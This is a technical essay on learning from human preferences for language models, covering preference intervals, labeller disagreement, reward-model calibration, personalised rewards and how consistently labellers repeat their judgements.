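The remedy is to keep the labellers' utilities separate and rank one response above another when all of them agree. In the table, each column of ratings from one labeller in one session can serve as a utility function, so there are six. If we write them as $v_1,\dots,v_6$, the rule is

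$$x \succ y \iff v_i(x) \ge v_i(y)\ \text{for every } i,\ \text{and } v_i(x) > v_i(y)\ \text{for at least one } i.$$

| Pair | Ranges | Interval rule | All six utility functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | [66, 74], [50, 60] | A wins | A wins |
| A and B | [66, 74], [40, 95] | Unranked | Unranked |
| B and C | [40, 95], [50, 60] | Unranked | Unranked |
| A and E | [66, 74], [64, 72] | Unranked | A wins |
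| B and B lowered by 30 | [40, 95], [10, 65] | Unranked | B wins |

This rule never reverses a ranking that the lowest-to-highest ranges support. If A's lowest rating is above C's highest, every labeller rated A above C. Narrower intervals don't guarantee this. For example, if the bounds are the 10th and 90th percentiles, labellers whose ratings fall outside them may disagree with the ranking.

We can also view the interval rule as ranking one response above another only when every utility function whose values lie within the bounds does so. This includes far too many functions. For example, one that gives A 66 and E 72 is enough to stop A from ranking above E, even though no labeller holds that view.

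The idea comes from economists who wanted a theory of utility without completeness. Aumann, in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962), showed that under certain conditions a person with incomplete preferences still has a utility function that agrees with every preference they have. But a single function cannot show which pairs of options are unranked, because it assigns numbers to those options too. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (2004), instead used a set of functions to represent preferences over lotteries, which are options that produce various outcomes with known probabilities. Under their conditions, a person considers one lottery at least as good as another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high under every function in the set. This result is directly relevant to language models because a policy is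 a lottery over responses.

### What the set costs in data

Two intervals can come from different people's ratings, so a developer who wants to know whether labellers agree that A is better than E needs the same people to judge both. Most of Ouyang and colleagues' comparisons had only one labeller, so they can't show whether labellers agree. Keeping individual ratings also takes more storage, because each response needs one number for every labeller or session instead of two numbers in total. With 100 labellers and 10,000 responses, that is a million ratings, and a developer would have to predict most of them with a model because collecting them all would cost too much.

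Unanimity is also very sensitive to mistakes. If all labellers prefer A to E but each independently picks E by mistake 5% of the time, 20 labellers will all pick A only 36% of the time, and 100 will do so 0.6% of the time. The participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reversed about a third of their choices after three days, so 5% is probably too low for close pairs. Averaging each labeller's sessions before comparing responses would reduce the noise.

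Developers could instead rank a pair when, say, 90% of labellers agree, but the resulting rankings can form a cycle. Suppose ten labellers rank ten responses. The first labeller ranks them from 1 to 10, the second puts response 2 first and moves response 1 to the end, the third starts with response 3 and ends with 1 and 2, and so on. Nine out of ten labellers then prefer response 1 to response 2, nine prefer 2 to 3, and so on up to the nine who prefer response 10 to response 1. Requiring unanimity prevents such cycles, as long as each labeller's own ranking is consistent.

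### What it costs in computation

Checking for agreement takes little computation if a developer has the ratings. For 16 responses and 100 labellers, there are 120 pairs of responses, so the check takes 12,000 comparisons of two numbers.

Constructing utilities from a partial ranking is harder. Drago and colleagues look for the fewest utilities that reproduce every preference and every incomparable pair. For A, B and C, two utilities suffice. One gives B 3, A 2 and C 1, which matches the ranking of labellers 1 and 2. The other gives A 3, C 2 and B 1, which matches labeller 3's. Finding the fewest utilities is NP-hard in general, which means that no known algorithm does it quickly for every large problem. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no fast algorithm can even guarantee a good approximation.

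Drago and colleagues therefore offer a faster method that may use more utilities than necessary. The number it needs is the size of the largest group of responses in which none is ranked above another, which is again two for the table. The hardness result matters little to a developer who knows which labeller supplied which rating, because the labellers already provide a set of utility functions, and it doesn't have to be the smallest one.

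Rankings of responses are also not enough to rank policies. In one of Drago and colleagues' examples, there are four possible outcomes, completely ordered from best to worst, and two policies that produce them with different probabilities:

| Outcome | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Evenly spaced utilities | Utilities with a very bad last outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.4 | 0.3 | 4 | 10 |
| Second | 0.3 | 0.2 | 3 | 9 |
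| Third | 0.1 | 0.4 | 2 | 8 |
| Worst | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |

With evenly spaced utilities, policy 1 has an expected utility of 2.9 and policy 2 has 2.7. With the other utilities, policy 1 has 7.7 and policy 2 has 8.1. Both sets of utilities are consistent with the ranking, so the ranking alone does not determine which policy is better.

Drago and colleagues say that one policy dominates another only if it does better under every utility function that fits the ranking. When the outcomes are completely ordered, this means the policy is at least as likely as its rival to produce the best outcome, one of the best two, one of the best three, and so on, and strictly more likely in at least one case. In one example, Policy 1 is more likely than its rival to produce one of the best two outcomes (0.7 to 0.5) but less likely to produce one of the best three (0.8 to 0.9), so neither policy dominates.

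When some outcomes are incomparable, the test must hold for every complete ordering consistent with the known preferences. Ten mutually incomparable outcomes have 3,628,800 such orderings. Drago and colleagues have no efficient algorithm for this case and conjecture that the problem is computationally hard.

The conjecture seems too pessimistic. The top few outcomes in a consistent ordering always form a group that includes everything preferred to any of its members, and every such group is the top of some consistent ordering. It is therefore enough to find the group on which a policy does worst relative to its rival. This is a maximum closure problem, which network-flow algorithms solve in time polynomial in the number of outcomes. However, a language model can produce too many responses to list, so developers would still have to work with a sample.

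### Incomplete preferences or missing information

In the invented example, each labeller ranks A and B the same way in both sessions, so no individual labeller has incomplete preferences about them. The pair becomes unranked only when we combine the labellers and require them to agree. The harder case is a single person who compares two responses and can say neither that one is better nor that they are equally good.

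Drago and colleagues treat such hesitation as part of the person's preferences. They object that most research on learning from preferences assumes people's choices are noisy evidence of a hidden numerical signal. Someone who accepts that assumption would reply that the person has exact utilities and hesitates because they haven't worked them out.

Choices alone may not show whether the coffee drinker has a slight preference between neighbouring cups or none. On the Bradley–Terry model, the drinker prefers each cup to the slightly sweeter one beside it, which appears as a small bias in repeated choices. If one cube has a lead of 3 over five cubes, the drinker chooses it about 95% of the time. If that lead accumulates evenly over the 400 steps, the drinker picks the less sweet of two neighbouring cups 50.19% of the time. Distinguishing this from 50% with the usual 95% confidence would take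 about 270,000 tastings, so for any realistic experiment the model makes nearly the same prediction as a semiorder in which the drinker has no preference between neighbouring cups.

Philosophers who believe in incomplete preferences often appeal to the small improvement described above. If someone cannot choose between two careers, and adding a small sum to one of the salaries does not help, they cannot have regarded the careers as equally good. This seems right, but it does not show that their preferences are incomplete. A person who does not know which career is better would hesitate in the same way, because the small sum would not resolve their uncertainty.

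Suppose a labeller cannot rank response X against response Y. We can test whether a fixed threshold explains this by improving X enough for the labeller to notice, then improving it noticeably again. By semitransitivity, a labeller with a fixed threshold must rank the final version above Y. If they still cannot decide, Y's interval is wider than a fixed threshold allows.

Existing preference datasets provide little evidence about whether labellers' preferences are complete. If the interface makes labellers choose, their preferences will look complete even if they find some pairs incomparable, and a "tie" button usually combines equal pairs with incomparable ones. Drago and colleagues assume that the preference relation is known and leave learning it from samples to future work. In a real dataset, two responses might be unranked only because no labeller compared them.

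A developer who can contact the labeller could provide more information, such as a fact-check of both responses, and ask again. If the labeller then ranks the pair, information was missing. If they still cannot rank it, their preferences may be incomplete, or the fact-check may have left out something they needed to know.

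## Disagreement between labellers

About 98% of the variance in response B's ratings lies between labellers, because labeller 3 dislikes B and the other two don't. The ratings don't show why labeller 3 dislikes B, and a developer should respond differently depending on the reason.

### Why people disagree about a response

Labellers may disagree because they have different values. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) discusses a prompt that asks for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One response says that physical discipline is not acceptable, and the other lists some methods. Labellers may also differ in taste, for example over length. Asked whether gold or silver makes the better gift necklace, one model wrote 356 words and another wrote 53. More labels would show how many people favour each response, but would not reduce the disagreement.

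Labellers may disagree because the request is unclear. For example, a user writes "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (PostgreSQL is a database program). One response describes how robust and scalable the server is, while the other prints a command prompt and waits for input. Labellers who prefer different responses might agree if they knew what the user wanted.

Labellers can also interpret the same task differently. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, asked people to rate the "quality" of responses and deliberately left the word undefined. In one item, a user insists on stealing a car. One response calls this illegal and dangerous and suggests Uber, while the other says everyone would be better off if people followed the law. A labeller might choose the first if they think quality means helpfulness, or the second if they think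 it means discouraging crime. Better instructions would reduce this disagreement but not eliminate it. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), even trained labellers agreed only moderately about personalised responses.

Finally, some labellers make mistakes. One HelpSteer2 prompt is a request for an algorithm that finds a generator of the multiplicative group of integers modulo n. A response recommends the sieve of Eratosthenes, which finds prime numbers. A labeller who doesn't know what the sieve does may prefer this response to a correct one.

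*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes training on genuine preferences and excluding or down-weighting "non-attitudes", which are answers people give only because the task requires one. Non-attitudes should change when the labeller answers again. Labeller 3 ranked B last in both sessions, so that ranking is unlikely to be a non-attitude. It could still be a mistake, because someone who misreads the instructions or holds a false belief will probably give the same answer next time.

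### How common each cause is

Zhang and colleagues studied two datasets whose individual labels they could obtain. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of responses, each compared by four people. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, and three to five people rated both responses in each pair from 1 to 5. The researchers counted a pair as contested if labellers disagreed about which response was better, unless all the labels were ties or slight preferences. They found that 39% of pairs were contested in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. In 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, each response had at least one labeller who significantly preferred it.

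The researchers then read 100 contested pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes of disagreement. To check the list, three of the researchers independently assigned causes to 50 new pairs per dataset, with moderate agreement (Cohen's kappa of 0.59 and 0.58). A pair can have several causes, so the percentages add up to about 160.

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
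| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| What the model is able to do | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Two different refusals | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preferences, not labelling errors. The table supports this only weakly. They inferred the causes from the responses without asking the labellers, and a difference in length is easy to see even if it influenced no one. To judge how much length matters, we would need to know how often responses differ as much in length in pairs the labellers agreed on.

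They also had no repeat labels, so some of the disagreement could come from labellers being inconsistent with themselves. Suppose each label has a probability $e$ of going against the labeller's usual preference. A labeller's choices in two sessions then match with probability $(1-e)^2+e^2$, so the 68.0% repeat rate in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* implies that $e$ is 0.2. Four labellers with the same underlying preference, each making independent slips at this rate, would still disagree about $1-0.8^4-0.2^4 = 59\%$ of pairs, more than the 39% in MultiPref. The comparison is rough, because the repeated pairs were probably harder than average and the 39% leaves out pairs with only slight preferences. Still, slips could account for a large part of the disagreement.

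No one seems to have replicated the list of causes on new data. The closest follow-up is *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026), which uses MultiPref, HelpSteer2 and two other datasets to compare reward models that predict a spread with ones that do not. It covers how to model disagreement but not what causes it.

### How reward models score contested pairs

A reward model that captured disagreement between labellers would give similar scores to the two responses in a contested pair. Zhang and colleagues tested this by training models based on Llama 3 8B and evaluating them on 500 held-out pairs from each dataset. They trained one model to predict the labellers' combined ratings in HelpSteer2. The average gap between its scores for the two responses was 1.57 points when labellers agreed on a winner and 0.86 when most of them called a tie. For contested pairs the gap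 was 1.22, and it rose to 1.34 when labellers significantly preferred opposite responses.

Training on every label instead of the majority vote made the model less confident in general, but no better at recognising disagreement between labellers. For MultiPref pairs with an agreed winner, the average Bradley–Terry probability of the model's chosen response fell from 0.79 to 0.67. For ties, it fell from 0.66 to 0.58.

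Opposite labels can also affect what a model learns about other pairs. In early experiments for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), reward models trained on a mixture of opposite preferences tended to learn irrelevant cues such as text format.

Zhang and colleagues' alternative predicts a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for each response's reward, and treats the difference between two rewards as normally distributed. A difference smaller than 0.5 counts as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference and anything larger as a significant preference. The researchers trained the model to match the share of labellers who gave each answer. Suppose two responses have equal means and independent rewards. If both standard deviations are 0.3, the model predicts that 76% of labellers will call a tie. If both are 2, it predicts that about 30% will significantly prefer one response and another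 30% the other. In both cases, a Bradley–Terry model gives each response a one-half probability of being preferred.

Zhang and colleagues measured detection with the AUROC, the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen contested pair as more divisive than a randomly chosen agreed one. Guessing scores 0.5. For ordinary models they treated a small gap between the rewards as a sign of conflict, and for the new model they also used the standard deviations.

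| Method | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 0.458 | 0.482 |
| Bradley–Terry, all labels | 0.438 | 0.489 |
| Mean and variance | 0.615 | 0.582 |
| Predicted distribution of 1–5 ratings | – | 0.648 |

The mean-and-variance model chose the preferred response about as often as the Bradley–Terry models, so the extra output did not reduce accuracy. But it detects disagreement poorly in absolute terms. Its result on MultiPref is also less impressive when compared with Nemotron, a large existing reward model. Nemotron scored 0.400, well below 0.5, because its reward gaps were usually larger for contested pairs. Treating large gaps as the sign of disagreement would have given a score of 0.600, almost as high as the new model's. On HelpSteer2, reversing the ordinary models' scores gives at most 0.52, so the improvement there is more convincing.

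A model that detects disagreement only weakly can still help someone search a large collection of prompts. Zhang and colleagues applied the model that predicts ratings to WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests, and inspected the 50 prompts it ranked as most divisive. In 21 of them, some responses complied and others refused, and another eight were unclear. But because width is predicted so poorly, a large predicted width for a single response is only weak evidence that people will disagree about it.

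### Labelling the same items twice

Dsouza and Kovatchev asked whether disagreement depends mainly on the item, the labeller or the format of the task. They took 720 prompts with two responses each from Anthropic's feedback data, half about helpfulness and half about harmlessness. Their 33 labellers were graduate students in computer science, and two of them labelled each item. Each labeller rated the responses separately from 1 to 5 and, at a different time, compared the two.

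Overall agreement was similar for ratings (weighted kappa 0.48) and comparisons (0.43), but the items that people disagreed about were mostly different. Dsouza and Kovatchev called an item ambiguous if its two labels were at least 3 points apart, which was true of about 10% of ratings and 13% of comparisons. The overlap between the two sets of ambiguous items was 0.25, on a scale where 1 means identical. Unrelated sets of these sizes would have an overlap of about 0.11. They conclude that disagreement depends more on the design of the task than on the item.

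This may overstate the effect of the format. Because the labellers did the two tasks at different times, some of their choices might have changed even if they had repeated the same task. They chose the same option in both formats for 60% of pairs, while two labellers comparing the same pair agreed 59% of the time. After correcting for chance, labellers agreed with themselves somewhat more than with each other (kappas of 0.50 and 0.40). We would need repeats in the same format to separate the effects of format and time.

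Whichever it is, the result is a problem for developers who filter out contested items. Dropping ambiguous items raised kappa to 0.70 or more, but most of those items would not have looked ambiguous in the other format. The result is also a problem for preference intervals, since a wide interval from one round of labelling may not be wide in the next.

To vary the labeller, Dsouza and Kovatchev compared humans with language models of up to 8 billion parameters, so their study provides little evidence about which kinds of people disagree. Pairs of models mostly agreed, with kappas of at least 0.75, and the few items they disagreed about were not the ones people disagreed about. Language models of this size would therefore be a poor way to estimate how wide a human preference interval should be.

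### Modelling people instead of ranges

If the differences between people are stable, a developer could learn a separate reward for each person or group. A range discards the information needed for this. B's range looks the same whether the people at its low end all belong to one minority or are scattered across the population.

Losing track of who gave which rating is more serious when people receive several responses. Suppose two responses each get a rating of 90 from half of users and 40 from the other half. If the same people dislike both, their average is 40 and everyone else's is 90. If each half dislikes a different response, everyone averages 65. Both responses have the interval [40, 90] in either case. Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, call the missing information "persistent annotator identity". They say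 that losing it is not an issue in the usual setting for language models, where each response stands alone. This understates the problem, because a conversation has many turns and most users come back.

Their own method learns a set of reward functions without knowing who supplied which label. It starts with many candidates and puts the comparisons in random order. At each comparison, it discards the remaining candidates that get it wrong, unless that would eliminate them all, in which case it skips the comparison. When two labels conflict, the method follows the one that comes first in the random order. Repeating this with new random orders produces a varied set of reward functions. The method then makes small random changes to these and starts again. A few comparisons from a new user are enough to choose a reward function from the final set.

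Without labeller identities, the method can also produce preferences that no labeller has. In the invented table, suppose the candidates are the six possible rankings of A, B and C. If an "A over B" label comes up before any "B over A", and a "B over C" before any "C over B", the survivor ranks A first, B second and C third. No labeller has this ranking, but it survives in two out of nine random orders on average. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues prove that, without noise, the best policy for each group is Pareto-optimal, but not that every Pareto-optimal policy is the best one for some group.

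Their experiment with language models supports their concession about single responses. They combined labels for helpfulness and harmlessness and tested the rewards on *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get harmful answers. An ordinary reward model failed on 25.1% of these. Their set of reward functions failed on 15.0% when they scored each response by the low end of its rewards. A model that predicts a separate distribution for each response failed on 13.4% with a similarly cautious rule, and was about as accurate on helpfulness. Discarding information about who held which view therefore did no visible harm in this test.

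Keeping labellers' identities in the data allows a more direct approach. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) trains one network to summarise a few of a user's comparisons as a short list of numbers $z$, and another to predict a reward $r(x,y,z)$. The first network outputs a distribution over $z$ to represent uncertainty about the user. Training makes the user's other choices probable under the Bradley–Terry model and penalises the distribution over $z$ for moving away from a fixed starting distribution.

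With Llama 2 7B and two types of simulated user, who preferred either helpful or honest responses, this model predicted 76.4% of choices correctly, compared with 47.2% for Bradley–Terry. This comparison overstates the model's advantage, because Poddar and colleagues had removed the pairs on which the two types agreed, and a shared reward can do no better than chance on the rest if both types are equally common. More usefully, the model still beat the alternatives when a quarter of the user's answers were wrong, slightly more than the error rate of 0.2 estimated above. With half of the answers wrong, it did as well as Bradley–Terry.

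Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, reduce what the model must learn about each person. Everyone shares the same base reward functions $\phi_k$, and user $i$ has only a set of weights:

$$r_i(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{i,k}\,\phi_k(x,y).$$

In the invented table, one base function could represent the ranking shared by labellers 1 and 2, and another could represent labeller 3's ranking. Cai and colleagues train the starting weights so that a few small adjustments will fit a new user, and their training emphasises users whose preferences the model predicts badly.

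Poddar and colleagues had to simulate their users because no large, realistic dataset of diverse preferences existed. *PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) has since compared several personalised models on real users as well. The table gives the percentage of choices each model predicted correctly for users who were not in the training data but had supplied a few labels.

| Model | PersonalLLM (simulated users) | Reddit summaries (real users) | Chatbot Arena (real users) |
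|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry on pooled labels | 89.0 | 64.3 | 78.1 |
| Cai and colleagues | 92.0 | 69.8 | 77.2 |
| Xu and colleagues | 95.5 | 70.1 | 81.0 |

Xu and colleagues' model also learns from responses without labels, so the second row is a cleaner test of personalisation. The model in that row gained 5.5 points over the pooled model on Reddit summaries but nothing on Chatbot Arena, where each new user supplied 12 labels. Xu and colleagues' model gained 2.9 points there, which is about as large as the variation between training runs. Personalisation seems to help real users in some settings, but much less than the experiments with simulated users suggested. There is also plenty of room for improvement, since the best model tested in *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) stayed below 76% accuracy in every domain.

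### When developers still need a range

Developers who prefer ranges can reply that they rarely know enough about individuals. The average labeller supplied about 225 labels for MultiPref and 75 for HelpSteer2, spread over many topics, and most users of a deployed model have supplied none. A developer who trains a single policy also needs it to work for everybody.

The shortage of labels matters less if people fall into a few groups. Suppose there are two equally common groups and labels are wrong 20% of the time. If a user is asked about a pair on which the groups disagree, one answer gives odds of 4 to 1 that the user belongs to the group it matches. Three answers that match the same group give odds of 64 to 1. A short questionnaire could therefore assign most users to the right group, if the developer knows which pairs to ask about. In simulated robot tasks, Poddar and colleagues achieved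 the same performance with half as many questions by choosing the most informative ones. If tastes are more idiosyncratic, the developer will learn little about a user from a few answers.

For a new user, developers can combine the two approaches. They could draw many values of $z$ from the starting distribution in Poddar and colleagues' model and calculate the reward for each. The spread of these rewards would be an interval across people. For response B, it might run from about 42 to 90. As the user answered questions and the developer learned more about them, the interval would narrow towards one end.

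A single policy can also give different users different responses if it takes $z$, or a description of the user, as an input. But developers sometimes want the same behaviour for everyone, especially when deciding whether to refuse a request. Zhang and colleagues mention the rule of refusing if any user thinks the model should. This rule depends on the lowest judgement, regardless of who made it, and a range preserves that judgement.

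Personalisation also works badly when people disagree because one of them is wrong. If a labeller believes that the sieve of Eratosthenes finds generators, a personal reward model will learn to predict high ratings for that answer, and a policy trained on those rewards will keep giving that labeller the wrong answer. Pooling labels helps because better-informed labellers can outvote the mistaken one.

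Developers could remove mistakes before training if they had a way to recognise them. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) filters out logically inconsistent labels and uses the term "disagreement" only for cases where labellers order two responses the same way but differ about how good each one is. Labeller 3 reverses the order of A and B, which doesn't fit that definition. If B contains a factual error that the other two missed, labeller 3 is the only one who rated it correctly, but a developer could find this out only by checking the response.

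## How one labeller's judgement varies with session and wording

In the invented ratings, labeller 1 gave response B 95 in the first session and 85 in the second. A developer who collected only the first rating would not know that the same labeller's rating could change by ten points. A *repeat label* is a second judgement of the same item by the same person, and it is the most direct evidence of how much one person's judgement varies.

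### What a repeat label measures

Suppose a labeller's ratings of a response vary independently between sessions, with standard deviation $\sigma$ around a long-run average. The difference between ratings from two sessions then has variance $2\sigma^2$, so a gap of $g$ points gives $g^2/2$ as an estimate of $\sigma^2$. Labeller 1's gaps for A, B and C are 4, 10 and 10, so the estimates are 8, 50 and 50. Their average is 36, which puts $\sigma$ at about 6 points.

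If labeller 1's ratings of a response are normally distributed, their long-run average should lie within 12 points of a single rating 95% of the time ($1.96 \times 6$). A second rating should lie within 17 points of the first, also 95% of the time ($1.96 \times 6\sqrt{2}$). The first range is a confidence interval for labeller 1's utility, and the second is a prediction interval for labeller 1's next label.

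Psychologists more often report *test–retest reliability*, the correlation between the scores from two sessions. This is less useful for building intervals, because a correlation stays the same when all the ratings shift or rescale together. The correlation between Labeller 1's two sessions is 0.99, although B's lead over C shrank from 45 points to 25.

Repeated labelling also needs a delay, since a labeller who remembers their first answer may give it again. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (2026), an expert annotated the same ancient myths three times, with gaps of five weeks to ten months. The researchers also ran language models on the myths ten times each, at nearly the same time, and treated the two kinds of repetition as measuring different things.

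Developers can also change something between the two labels, such as the order of the responses. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) recounts an experiment by Nisbett and Wilson in which people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They picked the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, and nobody mentioned position as a reason. Suppose a labeller comparing two equally good responses, A and B, picks the one on the right 80% of the time. If B is always on the right, it will look much better than A. If each response is on the right half the time, each wins 50% of the comparisons. It is therefore better to cancel order effects than to widen the interval to include them, because a response's position does not affect its quality.

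Developers can also reword the prompt or the question they ask the labeller. There is a stronger case for including variation from the prompt's wording in the interval, because users phrase the same request in many ways. Two ratings would differ somewhat even with the same wording, so measuring the effect of rewording requires a baseline. If each rating has variance $\sigma^2$ when the wording is fixed, and rewording adds $\omega^2$, the average squared gap between two ratings is $2\sigma^2$ with the same wording and $2\sigma^2+2\omega^2$ with new wording. With $\sigma = 6$, the baseline is 72. If rewording raised the average to 200, $\omega^2$ would be 64, and wording would contribute a standard deviation of 8.

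### How often people change their answers

In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025) asked crowdworkers to label the same texts twice, two weeks apart. The workers judged whether a text was offensive, what sentiment it expressed, whether one sentence followed from another (entailment), and whether a word such as "it" referred to anything (anaphora). Each of these four tasks had 50 items, chosen because earlier labellers had disagreed about them. Thirty people started, and the 16 who completed both rounds of every task changed their answers on an average of 25.8% of items.

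| Task | Two people agree | One person agrees with their earlier answer | Share of variation within people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | 68.3% | 74.4% | 81% |
| Sentiment | 63.6% | 69.2% | 85% |
| Entailment | 58.6% | 72.6% | 66% |
| Anaphora | 76.2% | 80.5% | 82% |
| Overall | 66.7% | 74.2% | 77% |

The last column is a calculation from the other two. Suppose labeller $i$ answers "yes" to an item with probability $p_i$, independently each time, and let $\bar{p}$ be the average of $p_i$ over all labellers. Then

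$$\underbrace{2\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})}_{\text{two people disagree}} \;=\; \underbrace{2\,\mathbb{E}[p_i(1-p_i)]}_{\text{one person changes their answer}} \;+\; 2\,\mathrm{Var}(p_i).$$

The variance term is the extra disagreement that arises because people have different leanings. The same split works with three possible labels. Overall, two people disagreed 33.3% of the time and one person changed their answer 25.8% of the time, so about 77% of the variation is within people. But in the invented ratings of B, 98% is between people.

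A developer who saw only one round of these labels would probably mistake much of the inconsistency within labellers for differences of opinion between them. The calculation is rough because the sample is small and the items were already contested. If some people remembered their earlier answers, the true share of inconsistency within people is even higher. Every participant's self-agreement was between 67.5% and 81.5%, so a few careless workers cannot explain the result. An earlier study of hate speech by some of the same researchers found 74.5% self-agreement over a similar period.

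Most researchers never ask a labeller to judge the same item twice. Abercrombie and colleagues searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers on language processing and found 56 that reported such repeat labels, mostly from a single session. Two of the 56 compared different delays between labels, and in both, labellers were less consistent after longer delays.

The closest evidence for chatbot responses comes from the three-day experiment in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*. Participants preferred the same response again in 73.9% of the 46 pairs where they had first called it "much better", but in only 58.6% of the 29 where they had called it "slightly better". We would expect this if the utilities in close pairs differ by less than the session noise. With so few comparisons, from only ten people, the difference could also be due to chance. When participants didn't repeat a preference, they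 may sometimes have switched to "about the same" rather than to the other response.

A labeller's judgement can also shift for a whole session. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two annotators judged whether examples of a rhetorical device in research papers were annoying. On 80 hidden repeats, one gave the same label 61 times and the other 67 times. One annotator called 5.6% of the examples from 2026 papers annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, labelled on a different day. The rate was flat within each batch. Repeats from a single day would miss such a shift, but it cancels out when a labeller compares two responses in the same session, if it affects both equally.

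Labellers are more consistent on some tasks. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), labellers judged how alike two responses were, then saw the same pairs again after a substantial delay and in reverse order. No rating moved by more than one point on a five-point scale. One point is a quarter of the scale's range, which still allows a fair amount of movement, but the result suggests that the 25% rate in Abercrombie and colleagues should not be treated as a constant of human judgement.

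### Different scores for identical content

*Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers should check whether labels reflect preferences before deciding how to combine them. Besides non-attitudes, it discusses *constructed preferences*, which people form on the spot from whatever considerations are on their minds. Someone with a constructed preference responds to real features of the item but may weigh them differently next time. Both ideas come from older research. In 1964, for example, Converse found that people's answers to the same political questions at different times were only weakly correlated.

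To see how common inconsistency is, the researchers searched two datasets for pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated. They counted a pair as inconsistent if the two ratings differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent, and in PluriHarms, 240 of 673 (35.7%) were.

The PRISM figure needs correcting because the search matched prompts, whereas PRISM participants rated responses. Of the 136 pairs counted as inconsistent, 135 had identical prompts but only 65 had identical responses. In the other 71, a person gave different scores to different responses, which is not inconsistent. Requiring both responses to come from the same language model as well left 44 pairs.

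Ghafouri and colleagues treat these 44 as repeats over time, but many probably come from a single screen. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) reports that participants scored responses by moving sliders from "Terrible" to "Perfect" without seeing the numbers. The opening prompt of a conversation went to up to four models. After that, each screen showed two responses sampled from the participant's favourite model. If the two samples were identical, the participant scored the same text twice on one screen. This would explain examples such as a thank-you message that twice received the same reply about investing tips, with scores of 100 and 50. A participant is unlikely to have typed the same message in two conversations and received the same reply both times.

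This explanation doesn't fit every case. One participant gave the same greeting scores of 10, 50 and 100, and three scores for one model's text require at least two screens. But the whole task, including a survey, took 70 minutes on average, so these scores probably still come from one sitting. We can therefore learn little from the PRISM cases about variation between sessions. Four of the nine examples in the paper also include a score of exactly 50, which may not be a judgement, because the participant could have left the slider untouched if it started in the middle.

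Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the median PRISM labeller was inconsistent on 56.4% of their own pairs, nearly three times the pooled rate of 19.9%. The two figures seem to come from different sets of pairs, although a median can also exceed a pooled rate if the people with the most pairs are the most consistent. A robustness check at the same similarity threshold lists 43,933 pairs, of which 54.9% are inconsistent. The reported average gap of 23.7 points for PRISM also fits this larger set. If 80% of pairs had gaps below 15, the rest would have to average more than 60 for the overall average to reach 23.7, whereas the 44 identical cases average 35.

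The larger set may consist mostly of responses that participants saw side by side. Four responses to an opening prompt form six pairs, so PRISM's 8,011 conversations could supply up to 48,066 pairs with identical prompts. If most of the set comes from such pairs, the 56.4% mainly reflects people giving different scores to different models' answers, which is what the sliders are for.

The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artefacts (such as a high score for a response that merely repeated the prompt) and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. The sample included only cases with a gap of at least 15 points, so these proportions do not describe PRISM as a whole. The proportions also depend on the researchers' view of what people could care about. For example, they classified all 18 greetings and similar exchanges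 as non-attitudes because they could not think of a preference that would explain the scores.

### Different ratings for reworded prompts

*PluriHarms* (2026) is a dataset in which people in the United States rated how harmful English prompts were. Since they rated prompts instead of responses, it offers only indirect evidence about the utility of a response. Ghafouri and colleagues found seven pairs of similar prompts and judged three to be the same request in different words. The other four differed in ways that should affect the rating, such as the age of a potential victim. These four pairs supplied 392 of the 673 observations and about two-thirds of the 240 large gaps, so the overall rate of large gaps, 35.7%, is a poor measure of inconsistency.

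The equivalent pairs are more informative. Of their 281 observations, 16.7% had gaps of more than 30 points.

| Equivalent pair | Mean harm rating, first wording | Mean harm rating, second wording | Gaps above 30 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Finding security flaws in an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a reactor's safety controls | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |

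The app and the reactor have similar rates of large gaps, but the averages suggest different causes. Ratings of the app moved in both directions, and their mean hardly changed. Ordinary inconsistency could produce this pattern, and we cannot tell how much of the movement the wording caused because nobody rated the same wording twice. The mean rating for the reactor fell by 14.9 points, which random inconsistency would be unlikely to produce.

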